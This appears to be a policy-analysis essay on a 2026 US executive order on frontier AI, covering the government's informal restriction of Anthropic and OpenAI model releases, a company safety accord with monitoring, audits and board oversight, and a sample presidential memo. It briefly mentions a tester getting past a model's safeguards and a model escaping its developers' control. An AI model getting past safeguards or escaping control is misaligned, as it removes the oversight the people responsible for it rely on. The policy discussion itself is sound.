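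The order does well on the first parts of the test. It names officials, gives them tasks within their existing powers and sets deadlines. The officials roughly met those deadlines, opening the clearinghouse about two weeks late and finishing the framework in early August, but they didn't publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

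### No licence, but a green light

No major developer seems likely to decline, given what happened to Anthropic. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

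On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release. Later that month CNBC's sources said the White House was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied in the same story that it approves releases (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

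The clause on licensing says only that nothing in its section of the order authorizes a mandatory licence. It doesn't stop officials from using other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore act under export control law without breaking the order.

It is less clear whether export control law allows this. The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The government had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. He finds the case for applying export controls strongest for a model's weights and much weaker for customers who use the model over the internet, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner had got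 past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

The letter also worked partly by luck, and a president who wants a reliable way to shut down a model still needs Congress. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. If a model escaped its developers' control inside an American laboratory with American staff, there might be no export for the Commerce Department to stop.

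The White House's denial can be literally true, because no law requires OpenAI to get approval. OpenAI still had good reason to wait for it. OpenAI spent 12 days in limited release before getting approval, while Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three weeks. If a lost day cost both companies the same, OpenAI would have needed to expect more than about a 60% chance of similar treatment (12 days out of 20) to justify waiting. But withdrawing a product that customers depend on costs far more than launching late, so a much smaller chance would have been enough.

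Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in statute. That is probably right, but a court can act only if somebody sues. A company that sues over a 12-day delay will antagonize the government, and its model will be outdated by the time it wins.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which could let officials give only one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested releases its own. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, with disclosure and court review. A president could order the disclosure now, without a new law.

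The informal system has no published standard, so nobody can tell whether officials are stopping a model because it is dangerous or because they are annoyed with its maker. People who worry about catastrophic risk may still welcome the system, since it delayed two powerful models while several bills were waiting for a vote. But when the Future of Life Institute asked for export controls on dangerous models in 2025, it wanted NIST to say which models were covered.

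### An accord with dates

Unlike the framework, the accord of 29 September can be read by anyone. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone and make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding.

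The dates that officials and the companies added on 3 December, as reported by CNA, make a short timetable.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

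The timing is odd because the auditors could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the directors may have to review compliance with standards that are a few days old. The first real test will come later in 2027, when the auditors have had time to find something. The value of that test will depend on how good and independent the auditors are.

The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that falsely claims to have met a milestone may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates it.

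The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which is legally risky. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The antitrust letter that Green-Lowe wanted someone to write would now be useful, though it would not stop private lawsuits.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force could check whether the companies meet their deadlines. Besides Clayton and Ferguson, its leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who could speed up hiring because he runs the government's personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the task force will look at how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. This is the right job for an executive task force. But Clayton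 has said that "the risk of not being first is high", so his report may recommend little that slows the companies down.

### Quick to start and easy to undo

A president can sign an order in a day, and the next president can revoke it as quickly, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110. An order can still be useful while Congress works on a law. Suppose a law passes in July 2027 and takes full effect 18 months later, in January 2029. Suppose also that an order takes effect in January 2027 and works half as well as the law until a new president revokes it in January 2029. Over the four years from January 2027, the order alone would provide the equivalent of 12 months of full protection, the law alone 24, and the two together 36.

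The order could become an excuse not to pass the law. With these numbers, it does more harm than good only if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large effect, so a president who wants a law should usually issue an order in the meantime. The president could reduce the risk by giving the order an end date or publicly asking Congress for the powers the order lacks.

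### A sample memo

The following memo is an illustration, written as if for the US president in December 2026. It uses only existing powers.

A US president could give five instructions on advanced AI without a new law. First, the commerce secretary would use existing authority over the department to appoint a permanent director of CAISI within 45 days, and CAISI would publish a summary of its tests of each model within 30 days of the model's release. The department's inspector general would tell the president about any missing summary, and CAISI could leave out technical details because they might help attackers. Second, under the president's authority over the agencies, the homeland security secretary would open a desk within 30 days that takes reports of AI incidents day and night and alerts the White House within an hour. White House staff would send it test reports at random times, but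 no federal law makes companies report. Third, within 120 days, the commerce secretary would use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require buyers under every new export licence for advanced AI chips to report where the chips are and allow inspections. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites, and a buyer with missing chips would get no more, though some buyers would turn to smugglers or Chinese chips. Fourth, the president would use authority over officials to require any official who asks a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model to put the reason, the legal basis and an end date in writing within 48 hours, starting on the day of the order. The White House counsel would send copies to the intelligence committees of Congress and publish a list every three months, but officials might hesitate in an emergency. Fifth, the president would use authority over the Super Intelligence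 Force to have it publish a list by 12 February 2027 of which companies have met each milestone in the accord. Its staff would ask for the auditors' contracts and the dates of the board meetings, and name any company that refuses, but a company that misses a milestone would face only embarrassment.
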